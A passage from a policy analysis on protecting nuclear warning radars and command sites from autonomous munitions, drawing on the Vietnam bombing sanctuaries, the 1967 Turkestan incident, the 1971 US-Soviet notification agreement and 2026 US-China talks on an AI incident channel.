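An adversary that discovers the change may take it for preparation for a disarming strike. Suppose Chinese officers see a 1 per cent chance that the United States is preparing to attack their nuclear forces. They think a government planning such an attack would lift its limit 90 per cent of the time, and one fighting only a conventional war 5 per cent of the time. If they learn that Washington has lifted the limit, the chance that it is preparing an attack rises to

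(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15 per cent.

The answer would be 90 per cent if they thought a government fighting a conventional war would lift the limit only once in a thousand cases, but 3 per cent if they thought it would do so 30 per cent of the time. Lifting a limit that seemed reliable will therefore cause more alarm than lifting one that did not.

The suspension may not stay secret, because newspapers print leaks and soldiers recover unexploded munitions. The adversary would then know that the government had suspended the limit and concealed the suspension. Announcing it avoids that, but warns the defenders and may prompt them to disperse their missiles.

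A government can reduce the alarm by publishing the conditions for suspension when it first makes the pledge. American officials faced a similar question in 1965, when they were considering a pause in the bombing of North Vietnam. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records that Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, saw a need to tell Hanoi that the bombing would resume if the effort failed. A government that announces a suspension should also say when it ends and, above all, which sites remain protected. A government that kept its rule secret from the start has nothing to announce, which is one advantage of secrecy.

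If nobody can lift the limit, commanders may refuse to buy weapons that carry it, or their workshops may remove it. A right to suspend it at any time, like the one in Shugart's proposed declaration, avoids this but reassures the adversary less. A reasonable compromise would let the head of government suspend protection for dual-use sites, but would permanently bar autonomous weapons from missile-warning radars and purely nuclear command posts. Commanders lose little by sparing those sites, which would cause the most alarm if attacked.

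### The prohibited zones over North Vietnam

The United States kept political exclusion zones throughout Rolling Thunder, its bombing campaign against North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968. Washington wanted to keep Chinese and Soviet forces out of the war, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts*. It closed areas around Hanoi, the capital, and Haiphong, the main port, and a buffer along the Chinese border. At first it also put airfields, anti-aircraft missile sites and fuel depots off limits. The United States also gave its heavy B-52 bombers only a very limited role in the North because it feared Chinese intervention, according to the Defense Department's *To Hanoi and Back*.

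The zones had two levels, much like a no-strike list and a restricted target list. The restricted zones reached 30 nautical miles from the centre of Hanoi and 10 from Haiphong, and pilots could attack only targets that Washington had approved. The prohibited zones inside them reached 10 and 4 nautical miles, and approval there was much rarer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* (2005) reports that officials in Washington decided the targets, timing and other details of the first mission. President Lyndon Johnson later chose many targets himself, often over lunch with a few advisers.

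American losses led to looser limits on attacking missile sites. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had restricted these attacks to avoid a confrontation with China or the Soviet Union. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of July 23* says the policy changed because a missile shot down an American fighter on 24 July 1965. The North Vietnamese concentrated their missiles inside the Hanoi-Haiphong sanctuary, which gave American commanders another reason to want it opened to attack.

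The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted a much wider campaign. Parks (1982) lists their proposals, which included cutting the road and rail links with China within six weeks, attacking ports and mining Haiphong harbour. In January 1967 the Pacific commander asked to destroy the military and industrial base around Hanoi and Haiphong, including seven power plants. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* reports that commanders in the field felt the restrictions led to American deaths.

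Johnson gave way in steps but sometimes reimposed limits. He allowed attacks on fuel depots near both cities in June 1966 and on a power plant in Hanoi in May 1967. The Super Sabre Society records that on 23 May his administration again banned attacks within 10 miles of Hanoi. In August he approved railway targets inside the Chinese buffer. That same month, Chinese forces shot down two American bombers that had strayed over the border after a raid elsewhere. Johnson stopped the bombing of most of the North in March 1968 and all of it in November.

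China sent anti-aircraft and engineering troops to North Vietnam, and the Soviet Union sent missile crews, but neither openly joined the war. Nobody can show that the zones were the reason. Johnson's example does show that a political leader can hold a limit against military pressure for years, though the exceptions grow as losses mount. Storing the zones in software would not have stopped him from approving those exceptions.

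### The attack on the Turkestan

On 2 June 1967 American aircraft attacked an anti-aircraft battery at Cam Pha, a port 50 miles from Haiphong, and hit the Soviet freighter Turkestan, killing one of the crew. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reports that Moscow protested at once and called the attack "an act of banditry". On 3 June Washington replied that its aircraft had attacked only legitimate military targets and that North Vietnamese fire had hit the ship. Washington later apologised.

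The denial rested on a false report. Pilots had orders not to bomb Cam Pha harbour. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Man From Thud Ridge* describes a pass lasting about five seconds. The lead pilot, Ted Tolman, said at his debriefing that he had not fired his cannon. His superior, Colonel Jack Broughton, had the gun camera film destroyed because he realised it was the only American evidence. HistoryNet quotes him as saying that the alternative was to throw the two pilots "to the wolves".

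Broughton's plan failed because the other side had its own evidence. The Turkestan's captain had radioed his superiors, and the ship had 67 holes in it, according to Báo Nghệ An's *The Soviet Premier's Strange Gift to the US President*. By 20 June Washington had conceded that its aircraft might well have hit the ship, and Ledger-Star's *AGAIN, THE U.S. FACE IS RED* (1967) attacked the government for once again issuing an early denial and then admitting the truth. Rolling Thunder Remembered's *RIPPLE SALVO… #454… COLONEL JACK BROUGHTON STANDS UP… but first…* reports that a court-martial acquitted Broughton and the pilots of conspiring to break the harbour rule, because the film was gone, and convicted Broughton only of destroying government property.

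The Soviet Union could wait eighteen days to learn the truth about a freighter, but a government that had lost a warning radar could not. The crew of an autonomous weapon still has careers to protect, so a crew that loaded an old no-strike list would have the same motive as Broughton to destroy the record. Sending a hash of the launch record to a neutral party before the munition flies removes most of the temptation, because a missing record would itself be evidence.

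### Whether a limit would survive a larger war

Shugart expects the pressure of large-scale combat to override limits on lethal autonomy. He argues in CNAS's report that China and the United States would each try to cut the other's communications, so their weapons would need some autonomy to fight at all, and that the stakes would be enormous. The history of the Vietnam zones partly supports him, since the loss of one fighter opened a whole class of targets to attack.

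His argument is strongest against rules that forbid or restrict autonomous attack in general. A no-strike list leaves the weapons autonomous and closes only a tiny part of the adversary's territory to them. Higher stakes can also strengthen a limit meant to prevent nuclear war. In the Korean War, American bombers did not attack the air bases in Manchuria, although enemy fighters flew from them, because Washington feared a wider war. In the Second World War, the main powers did not use poison gas on European battlefields, partly because each side expected the other to retaliate with it.

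These examples also have limits, because American survival was not at stake in Korea or Vietnam, and gas offered less military advantage than destroying an enemy's headquarters would. Shugart is therefore probably right about dual-use headquarters and communications hubs, which commanders would badly want to hit, but less likely to be right about radars used only to detect nuclear missiles.

### The first hours after a wrongful attack

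If an autonomous munition hits a listed radar, the state that launched it should first stop launching munitions with the same software or the same version of the list, because a shared fault could send more of them to protected sites. It should recall any already in flight that it can still reach, and hold back crewed attacks near the radar, since another strike there would make any explanation of the first hard to believe. Commanders will resent losing the weapons in the middle of a battle. A pause limited to areas near listed sites would restrict them much less.

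The owner should then notify the adversary, if possible within minutes. A missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia, so an explanation an hour later may be too late. In the first message, the owner should state only what it knows, such as when and where the strike happened, that nobody ordered it, that launches have stopped, and when the next message will come. It should not blame a malfunction or the enemy's jamming before anyone has checked. Washington's denial over the Turkestan made its later apology less credible. Sometimes the victim will know about the strike first, so the owner's duty officers also need authority to reply "we are checking" when asked.

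Someone outside the unit that launched the weapon, preferably the list's auditor, should take custody of the launch records, maintenance logs and remaining munitions from the same batch. The owner can then release the launch record and tell the adversary's engineers how to compare the wreckage with the monitor's published code, so that the adversary can test the owner's explanation for itself.

The owner could also help fill the gap in the victim's warning by sharing its own data. At the end of 1999, when the United States and Russia feared that computer date errors might cause false alarms, Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado and watched American missile-warning data. In a war, Moscow would suspect that the data were false, so sharing would work best if both sides had arranged it beforehand.

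### The 1971 agreement

Washington and Moscow already have a duty to notify each other of some of these events. Under the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed on 30 September 1971, each must notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects or if there are signs of interference with warning systems or their communications. The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. They are to send urgent messages mainly over the hotline, the direct link between the capitals. The agreement has no end date.

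This duty suits a mistaken drone strike in one respect, because it applies regardless of who caused the interference or why. It could arguably have covered Ukraine's attack on Armavir. But it falls on the government that notices signs of interference, which after a strike will usually be the victim. If the victim suspects an attack, it may not want to reveal that its warning system is impaired. The attacker has only a looser duty, in situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents, to act in ways the other side is less likely to misread. The agreement does not forbid attacks on warning systems. A short addition to it could require a government to report at once any strike by its own weapons on a warning or nuclear command site, intended or not.

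### The US-China incident channel

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as writing "SI incidents", from President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese State Council as writing "AI incidents". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

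Neither announcement defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel, what the two sides must report, or what should happen after an alert. Experts' examples in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were mostly civilian, such as an AI agent that breaks into websites or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

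Before the summit, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed something closer to a nuclear no-strike rule. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Jiang wants a red line against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, which would cover drones as well as hacking programs. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. Officials could use it to say whether an act was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. Neither government has formally adopted these proposals.

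Other specialists think such plans ask too much too soon. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend regular exchanges between technical experts, perhaps with a commitment to make contact between meetings when something urgent happens. They would postpone red lines until the two countries trust each other more. Even that commitment to make contact would help after a mistaken strike, provided that the technical staff could reach military commanders.

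Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He did not define "major", and either government could say that the major action was launching a wave of loitering munitions, which a person had ordered. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that the two leaders and Vladimir Putin also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

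Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), updated on 21 November, reported that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working.

If an American drone hit a Chinese warning radar now, Washington would have to explain the strike over older links between the two countries' leaders and between their militaries. CNAS warned in 2024 that Beijing seemed to treat military links as a reward for good American behaviour, so China might not answer when Washington most needed to reach it.
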